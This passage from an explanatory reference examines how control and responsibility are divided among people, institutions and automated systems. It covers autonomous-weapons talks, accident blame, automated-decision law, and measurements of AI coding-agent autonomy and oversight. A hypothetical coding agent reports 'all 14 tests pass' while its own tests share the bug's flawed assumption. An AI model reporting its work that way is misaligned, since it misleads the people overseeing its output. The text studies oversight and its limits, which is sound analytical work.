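The new word order remained when in den Bosch presented the report the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed among the report's elements a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". He said the report also specified how people exercise "such control and human judgment" and what measures are relevant.

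Türkiye had already said on the afternoon of the 4th that references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard beyond the existing laws of war. It added that they "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye asked the chair to record this interpretation, but it is not in the adopted text. Most others probably held a similar view, since Norway and Pakistan had also accepted that control need not be constant or direct.

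The experts lost other safeguards in the final hours. Yu summarises a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats led a rewrite which removed requirements to operate these weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner and to have a human review AI-selected targets before an attack. Removing the review requirement bears directly on strikes like the one at Minab. Austria told the later meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had gone. This fits the Post's account but doesn't confirm who was responsible.

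Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an October analysis in EJIL: Talk!, has a more sceptical subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?"

### The November conference

When the treaty's members met in Geneva for their Review Conference in November 2026, most wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was still calling for "meaningful human control over the use of force" in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

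At around two in the morning on Saturday the 21st, the conference's draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text had become "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions, and the members agreed to that version.

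The experts have 2027 and 2028 to do this. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the experts work by consensus, Russia or the United States could still block a binding text in 2028.

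### What the ambiguity lets states agree on

Russia and Austria both accepted the experts' report. At the September meeting that followed, Russia called human control an important element in complying with the laws of war but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Both could accept the phrase "control and human judgment" without giving up these positions.

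The words also leave open when people must be able to act. Suppose the port's duty officer can switch the battery on but can't switch it off until its six-hour cycle ends. Her admiral decided before activation that using it would be lawful. On Israel's account of judgement, the admiral's decision and the battery's settings could be enough. On Norway's account, they would stop being enough once the first air ambulance took off, because the law would then require a new judgement and nobody could apply it to the battery.

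The phrase's ambiguity has some value, because it kept states with incompatible positions in the same talks, where they agreed on a definition and on the principle that machines do not carry legal obligations. An explicit demand for continuous control would have driven several of them away and might have ruled out defences that protect civilians from missiles. But a government can't show that it controls the battery just by quoting the phrase. It would have to state who can still stop the firing after the ambulance takes off, and how that person would find out about the flight.

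## Match legal and moral responsibility to actual control

If the battery in the invented port shot down an air ambulance, an inquiry would probably start with the duty officer, whether or not she could have stopped it from firing. When courts, employers and newspapers have to decide who should answer for an outcome, they tend to begin with whoever was closest to it.

An investigator who has followed the earlier steps knows roughly who could have changed a decision and whose contribution did change it. The next step is to write down whom other people hold responsible and compare that with these findings. If they don't match, either people are blaming someone who had little control, or the investigator has missed something that person could have done.

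Some mismatches between responsibility and control are fair. The head of the housing office answers to the tribunal for refusals she has never read, but she could give the clerks more time or stop using the program. Mismatches are worrying when the responsible person can change neither the decision nor the arrangement behind it. The bankers who had to explain an underwriting system's refusals were in that position, and the dairy operator whose colleagues blamed him for obeying a false alert was close to it.

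### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. She compares the human to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the human protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone planned it.

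Her first case is the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's management, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

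Her second case is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its usual protection against stalling. A junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning started again.

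Elish attributes the blame that followed partly to the rules. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" over it. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover itself causes a crash, no certification covers the failure, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially be at fault.

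The Air France pilots had more than four minutes to respond, and lowering the nose takes seconds. They had some control and a real chance to save the aircraft, even if the cockpit made the problem hard to understand. Elish's stronger point is that many news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only late in the story that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Hardly anyone blamed the technicians. The facts came out slowly, after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended. She expects crumple zones mostly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the equipment worked as designed.

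Her evidence is a few accidents she selected and their press coverage, but experiments have found a similar pattern. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a two-member bank team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and had no information about which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did this even when asked to imagine being the human.

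The participants apparently reasoned that an AI has less autonomy because it works within limits that people set. That is true, but it is at least as much a reason to hold whoever set the limits responsible as it is to hold the AI's human colleague responsible. The studies used imagined scenarios, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a real bank.

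### Tempe and Key Largo

Elish wrote about the Uber crash in Tempe before prosecutors had decided whether to charge anyone. She noted that the police chief had said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and she expected the operator to become the crumple zone. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

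The prediction came true, but the case is a poor example of someone being blamed for what she could not control, because the operator could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. Responsibility did not match control at Uber, where nobody else faced criminal charges even though accident investigators found that the company did too little to supervise its operators. Because the operator pleaded guilty, no jury compared her part with the company's.

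For the company, her lapse is one of many across a fleet. Suppose 100 operators are driving and each is distracted 1 per cent of the time. On average, one car has nobody watching the road at any given moment. Each operator controls whether she looks away, while the company controls how often this happens overall, through shift lengths, a second person in the car or a monitored camera. It is therefore consistent to blame the operator for her lapse and the company for the rate of lapses.

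In August 2025, a Florida jury found the driver George McGee 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

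McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. The jury put the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The driver therefore bore two-thirds of the fault, and the company got a bill of about $243 million.

Those percentages measure fault, which is different from influence. If McGee had watched the road, the crash probably would not have happened. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could also have prevented it by blocking Autopilot on such roads, using a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. If they are right, either party alone could have prevented the crash, so their influences do not add up to 100 percent. A jury's shares must add up to 100 percent, so the jury was comparing how badly each party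 had behaved.

Tesla's supporters dispute the claim about prevention. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee was steering with one hand and overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car available in 2019 could have saved him. The accelerator matters because a safeguard that the driver was overriding would not have helped. The comparison with other cars may excuse Tesla under Florida law, which judges a design by what was technically possible at the time, but it is less relevant to control because Tesla may have been able to build something its rivals had not.

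Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the company in July. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

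If the verdict stands, it will be some evidence that moral crumple zones can be avoided. Elish's account suggests why one only partly formed in this case. The jury heard the evidence six years after the crash, when the first headlines no longer mattered much, and the plaintiffs had a strong reason to keep the driver's share of the blame low because Tesla would pay only for its own share.

### One loan under four sets of rules

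Crash cases are about who was at fault, whereas laws on automated decisions are mostly about whether a human took part at all. People usually gain extra rights when no human did, which gives organisations a reason to add one to the process. Lawmakers have therefore had to say how much that human must do.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a personal loan after a credit agency's program gives her a low score. The loan officer who sees the score may ask for bank statements and has the authority to lend anyway, but the bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with scores this low. One officer might click "refuse" as soon as she sees the score. Another might read the statements, think about them, and also refuse.

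Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions permitted by law, usually with a right to human review. Banks seemed able to avoid the rule because an officer signs every refusal, so the decision is not "solely" automated. Regulators partly closed this loophole with guidance that a token gesture does not count and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result.

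The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the details secret, and said its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The German court hearing her case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

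The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would not owe the woman an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score was made. In effect, the court attributed the decision to the party whose contribution determined the outcome.

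Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that score people's creditworthiness because the Act lists them as high-risk. It would apply even if the officer read the file carefully and the refusal was not automated. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires the bank to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

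The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on such decisions. A bank may now generally automate a loan refusal that does not use especially sensitive data, but it must tell the applicant, let her contest the decision and provide a human to review it. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it.

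California's privacy agency has written the most concrete test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial rules, so the test may not cover an ordinary consumer loan. The table assumes that it does.

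| Rule | Officer who clicks | Officer who reads the statements |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection after SCHUFA | The score counts as an automated decision | Probably the same, because a low score still nearly always means refusal |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies; the bank's oversight looks inadequate | Applies; the bank's oversight may be adequate |
| Britain | Automated, so the applicant gets the safeguards | Probably not automated |
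| California | Automated | Not automated, if she understands the score |

The first officer is a problem under all four sets of rules, but the rules give different results for the second because they test different things. The SCHUFA test is close to a test of effective influence, while California's is mostly about ability and formal authority. The second officer could have approved the loan, but the score may still have settled the decision. An investigator therefore cannot infer who had influence from a lawyer's finding that "a human decided."

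The SCHUFA test has the same weakness as an agreement rate. An officer who refuses 97 of 100 low scorers might be following the score, or the applicants' statements might show that 97 of them cannot repay. A bank could find out which by altering the score on a sample of files, as suggested for the housing office, but no rule in the table requires it to do so.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

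Sarah Sterz and colleagues offered a fuller test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise it, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have all of the following:

- *Causal power*: the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
- *Epistemic access*: enough knowledge to recognise the risk and deal with it.
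- *Self-control*: command of their own actions, which someone exhausted or drunk may lack.
- *Fitting intentions*: the motivation to do the job properly.

The first two are close to what this reference means by control. The other two explain why someone with control may not use it. A loan officer might have the authority to lend and a full set of statements, but be reviewing her two-hundredth file of the day, or have a manager who questions every override but never a refusal. She would still formally meet California's test if she opened the statements.

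The conditions also help assign blame. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked epistemic access because the plant's designers had not given them a water gauge. In Tempe, the operator had brakes and a windscreen but was not paying attention to the job. It is natural to question whoever was supposed to supply the missing condition. In Tempe, that means the operator first and then the company that left her alone with a monotonous task.

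Faas and colleagues show how easily the last two conditions slip. In four workshops, they asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Each group had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or

(20 × 60) / 82 ≈ 15 seconds per answer

Many participants tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on areas where the AI was likely to be weak, or on borderline grades where a point mattered to the student. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was. These were small workshops about designing an interface, so they provide little evidence of how many errors people in this role catch, but they suggest that "check the output" is a bad job description.

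The four conditions could be circular. If an overseer misses an error, someone can always say afterwards that she must have lacked epistemic access. The conditions are a useful test only if somebody checks them beforehand, for example by planting errors.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks most laws requiring human oversight should not have been written in their current form. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong or biased. He also argued that because the policies assume people can do this, an agency may justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the human who reviews it, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

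Green proposes reversing the burden of proof through what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to have a human there. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain that lawmakers may want a human to correct mistakes, keep the service running when the system breaks, give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, slow the process down, or be someone who can be held liable. They complain that lawmakers rarely say which of these jobs they mean, and so rarely give the human what that job needs.

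This does help with the loan. An officer who cannot judge the score may still listen to the applicant, discover that the agency has confused the applicant with somebody else, and explain how to get the record corrected. A bank that hired the officer for this should give her time and a telephone. But the reply leaves much of Green's objection unanswered, since a bank that advertises the officer as a check on accuracy still needs to show that she is one. And if her only real job is to be liable, the law has deliberately created a moral crumple zone, a danger Crootof, Kaminski and Price are well aware of.

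Another reply is that oversight need not depend on one person reviewing one case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides it into layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer hears about repeated faults, and a compliance officer can use patients' complaints to demand retraining. The paper also acknowledges that oversight can create an "illusion of human control" when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. This layered approach is close to Green's own position, because it moves much of the useful work from the reviewer to the institution.

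Green's first criticism is too sweeping if it means that people never catch errors. In the emissions experiment described earlier, they caught most of the typing mistakes, though far fewer of the misapplied rules. This makes his demand for evidence more reasonable, because how well people catch errors depends on the task, and an agency cannot know how well they do without checking. His proposal is weak on individual cases. Even if an institution approves a scoring system that is accurate overall, a woman whom the system has confused with somebody else will still need a person who can reopen her file.

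### Whether a machine can be a teammate

What people call a machine can also shift responsibility. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), object to words such as "collaboration" and "co-worker". They argue that collaborators have similar status, with comparable abilities to act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. A machine may have much freedom in how it pursues its ends, but at least one human always chose those ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. In most workplaces, the employer owns the machine. Calling it a colleague draws attention, and with it responsibility, away from the people who made it and set its goals.

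People usually defend treating a human and an AI as one system on practical grounds. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out what a machine needs for joint work. Its partners must be able to predict and redirect its actions, and it must signal its status and intentions. A designer who thinks of an autopilot as only an instrument may never consider what it should signal to the pilots before it changes mode. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* extends this to ethics. It argues that each party's actions may be correct in themselves and still produce a wrong together, so we should assess the collaboration, starting with how well each party can monitor the other.

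In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of calling an AI an "employee". They gave 1,261 managers the same documents, which contained planted errors, and told them that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Averaged over all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes.

The label did matter for the 23 per cent of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. They caught 16 per cent fewer errors when the draft came from an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool, and asked for a further review 44 per cent more often. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 more to the AI. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), O'Donnell reports an 18 per cent drop in errors caught without mentioning that the draft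 paper found the effect only in this group. That limit matters because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but not the organisation charts. Firms with AI on their charts tended to be larger and keener on AI, so something other than the charts might explain why the label had an effect there.

This is compatible with the finding by Nyilasy and colleagues that people blamed the human more when the teammate was an AI. They compared an AI teammate with a human one after something had gone wrong, whereas Wiles and colleagues compared two names for an AI while managers were deciding whether to sign. A manager might check less because the "AI employee" seems accountable, and everyone else might still blame the manager afterwards. The manager would then have unwittingly helped create a moral crumple zone.

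Neither study shows responsibility moving away from makers, which is what Evans, Robbins and Bryson fear most. Nearly all the responsibility that the managers shed went to the AI. The fear is plausible, because people have less reason to ask who built a machine that looks accountable. To test it, a study would have to include the supplier among the parties that participants can blame.

The two sides conflict less than their vocabulary suggests. Coordination depends on who needs to tell whom what, and a machine can take part in it without being anyone's peer. Klein, Woods and colleagues conceded that no machine then foreseeable could fully enter into the kind of agreement that human teammates make. Evans, Robbins and Bryson have no reason to object to an autopilot that announces its mode changes. Both views also draw attention to the designer, who decided how well the parties to a collaboration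 can monitor each other.

They do conflict over what to call the program and where an inquiry should end. A bank that calls its scoring program "Alex" and gives it a job title gets no better coordination than a clear display would provide, and its officers may check the program's scores less. An ethical assessment that blames "the collaboration" is also incomplete. If the officer and the program each did what the bank expected and a woman was still wrongly refused, someone at the bank chose the cutoff score and how much time and information the officer had, and that person can change all three.

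## Apply the same checks to AI agents and AI-assisted oversight

The bank's loan officer sees one score and makes one decision. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent may type two sentences and come back to finished work that involved dozens of choices made while she was away. The agent lists some of these choices in a summary and may have asked permission for a few. By accepting the work, she accepts every choice in it, including those she never heard about. An investigator therefore has to examine the choices made during the task as well as the final approval.

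### One coding task

Suppose a bug in the housing office's program makes it reject some families as late even though they applied on the last permitted day. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug and add tests. The agent finds that the program uses the date a clerk first opened the application. The agent could instead use the time the family pressed "send" or the time the server finished processing the form. It picks the processing time, which nearby code already uses.

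Most forms take seconds to process, so the change helps most of these families. But on a busy last evening, a form sent at 11.50 may wait in a queue until after midnight, and the program will still refuse it. The decision table for the task looks like this:

| Decision | Who frames the options | Who proposes | Who selects | Who executes | Who can stop it in time | Who sets the rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
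| Fix the bug | Developer | Developer | Developer | Agent | Developer | Office managers |
| Use the processing time | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Developer, if she reads the code before release | Nobody |
| Choose which cases to test | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Developer, if she reads the tests | Developer, by asking for tests |
| Reopen last month's late refusals | Agent | Agent | Developer, by answering a permission request | Agent | Developer | Developer, through the agent's settings |
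| Release the new version | Office's release procedure | Agent, through its summary | Developer | Release software | Developer | Office managers |

The agent's summary, "Fixed the deadline check; all 14 tests pass", is true, but the tests pass because the agent wrote them using the same assumption about time as the check. The developer chose the goal and must approve the release. Yet the decision in the second row determines which families get money, and her only role in it is that she might have noticed the problem. The office could have helped her by writing down beforehand what counts as the time of an application.

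### Who decides in real coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to count such choices. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it).

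The housing developer's session fits this pattern. Choosing the processing time would probably count as execution, because it is a choice about what code to write, but it changes who qualifies for rent support. The averages can hide such a choice because the measure counts all decisions equally. A model that reads a transcript may also miss a choice that neither party mentioned.

A user can also make a planning decision by choosing from a list that the agent drew up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. In those cases, the user chooses from options that Claude has framed.

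Reading everything would help, but it takes a long time. In the 400,000 sessions, a typical user sent about four prompts, and each set off some ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, one session would take

(4 × 2,400) / 240 = 40 minutes

to read. Users whom the model rated as experts got even more, about 3,200 words a prompt against 600 for novices. Inside Anthropic the volume is larger still. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read all that their agents wrote. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead, and these tools become another place where somebody decides what a person gets to see.

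### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can turn the requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

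Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one human message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, without approving every action. In the terms used earlier, these users have changed from gates for each action to switches.

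That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Turns also differ in length, with about 12 actions per prompt in expert sessions and about five in novice sessions. If experienced users resemble the experts and newcomers the novices, 100 turns by experienced users contain nine interruptions in about 1,200 actions (0.75 per 100 actions), and 100 turns by newcomers contain five in about 500 (one per 100). This suggests that experienced users may step in less often per action, though the comparison is rough because one study sorts users by number of sessions and the other by skill at the task.

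An interruption also rarely stops the action that prompted it. A command to delete a file runs in well under a second, so the user can usually stop only what comes next. This matters little if she can restore the file. Anthropic's classifier judged only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 sampled actions through its public interface for developers to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

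Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little. Models have improved a lot since, so the longest turns may well be longer now. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, although Anthropic can't see reviews that its customers carry out later.

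Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Like a low override rate, the drop in interventions could mean that Claude did better work, that staff paid less attention, or both.

There is less independent evidence. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Ruanqianqian Huang and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers kept control of the design and used their expertise to direct the agents, which supports Anthropic's interpretation. But people may well supervise more carefully when a researcher is watching. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is less intrusive. It combines Claude Code's activity logs with records from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Researchers can use such records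 to check whether people later rewrote what an agent produced.

### What it means that Claude "led" 26 per cent

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. A year later the company published a different kind of figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which came out in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. (The Reuters account, by Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the starting point at 1 per cent in March.)

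"Led" comes from a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised for rating more than sixty research tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines its levels roughly as follows:

- 0, *not used*: AI adds nothing.
- 1, *marginal*: AI is occasionally convenient.
- 2, *assists*: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3, *collaborates*: AI does large parts under close direction, and the human makes the calls.
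- 4, *leads*: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. The human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- 5, *autonomous*: AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic put none of the measured work at the top level. Its own models did the rating, so Claude was in effect judging its own contribution. The ratings could overstate or understate Claude's role. For example, a researcher may have worked out the whole plan with a colleague, leaving a record in which Claude seems to do everything. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic could check its figure by having researchers and outsiders rate a sample without seeing the models' scores.

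Anthropic adds that Claude did this work under human supervision, but the definition of level 4 already includes supervision, so this doesn't show how much the supervisors changed. Suppose two researchers each ask Claude why a training run is unstable. Each time, Claude runs 40 experiments and concludes that the cause is the learning rate, a setting for how fast the model adjusts. Both tasks would score 4, even if one researcher accepts the answer and the other notices that Claude never varied the order of the data, sends the work back, and gets a different answer.

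The scale also rates who completes the work, not who makes the important choices. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger as AI moving from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A person can still make the one choice that matters in a level 4 task, while a single suggestion from Claude might set the direction of a level 2 task. So 26 per cent of the work could account for much more or much less than 26 per cent of the control.

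Some of the supervision cannot be human. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened every action beforehand. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. August has about 2.7 million seconds, so the screening made more than

1,000,000,000 / 2,700,000 ≈ 370 decisions a second

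and must have been almost entirely automatic. The people who wrote its rules had anticipatory control. A researcher who reads a result has another kind, and "supervision" covers both.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports on an outside assessment of Anthropic's research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the full evidence would tell readers only how far AI sped up the research, so they would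 still need to ask who chose its direction.

### Formal authority over research

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves. But OpenAI maintains in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people in its laboratory still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

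This statement describes formal authority, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, explain why it isn't enough. They define authority as permission to turn a contribution into a consequential decision or action, and tie that permission to particular actions. An agent whose role is "critic" may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it. They distinguish this formal authority from effective influence. Whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it.

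If an agent runs 40 experiments and presents the three most promising, the researcher decides which to pursue, as OpenAI says. But she may never learn that one of the other 37 gave an odd result she would have followed up.

Zheng and colleagues count a human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint may be ceremonial. The housing developer could have asked for more tests or refused the release, but the objection about processing time was not in the summary, so she met the first condition only if she read the code. These conditions are worth checking for any approval, but a person who could do all three things may never do any of them. The framework is a proposal without experimental support, so a laboratory that adopts it should also count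 how often people ask for checks and record what changes as a result.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring influence. The test took difficult moments in real research sessions and compared the researcher's next step with Claude's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports results of 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That article first describes the test as measuring whether Claude could choose a *better* step, but then presents the figures as how often Claude *matched* the human.

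If Claude's step was better 64 per cent of the time, researchers have reason to defer to it. If it was only the same, they would have no reason to override it in those cases. Either way, the figure compares two judgements and doesn't measure which one the research would follow when they differ.

### A person and an assistant as one overseer

Human judgement also goes into making the models. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad, which they increasingly can't do when the answer is a long proof or a large program.

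One proposed remedy is to give the judge an AI assistant that points out flaws, finds evidence or argues a side, and to treat the two as one overseer. If the pair can judge a stronger model than the person could alone, that model might then help judge the next one. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*.

Early experiments gave some grounds for optimism. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people consult an unreliable chatbot while answering hard exam and reading questions. In this design, known as sandwiching, the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts who supply the right answers. People using the chatbot did substantially better than either the people or the chatbot alone. The same year, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50 per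 cent more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no such benefit from giving people short arguments for opposing answers to reading questions.

A later paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), looked more closely at what each party contributes. Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. The people apparently helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. That is useful, but the model still decides most of what the person considers.

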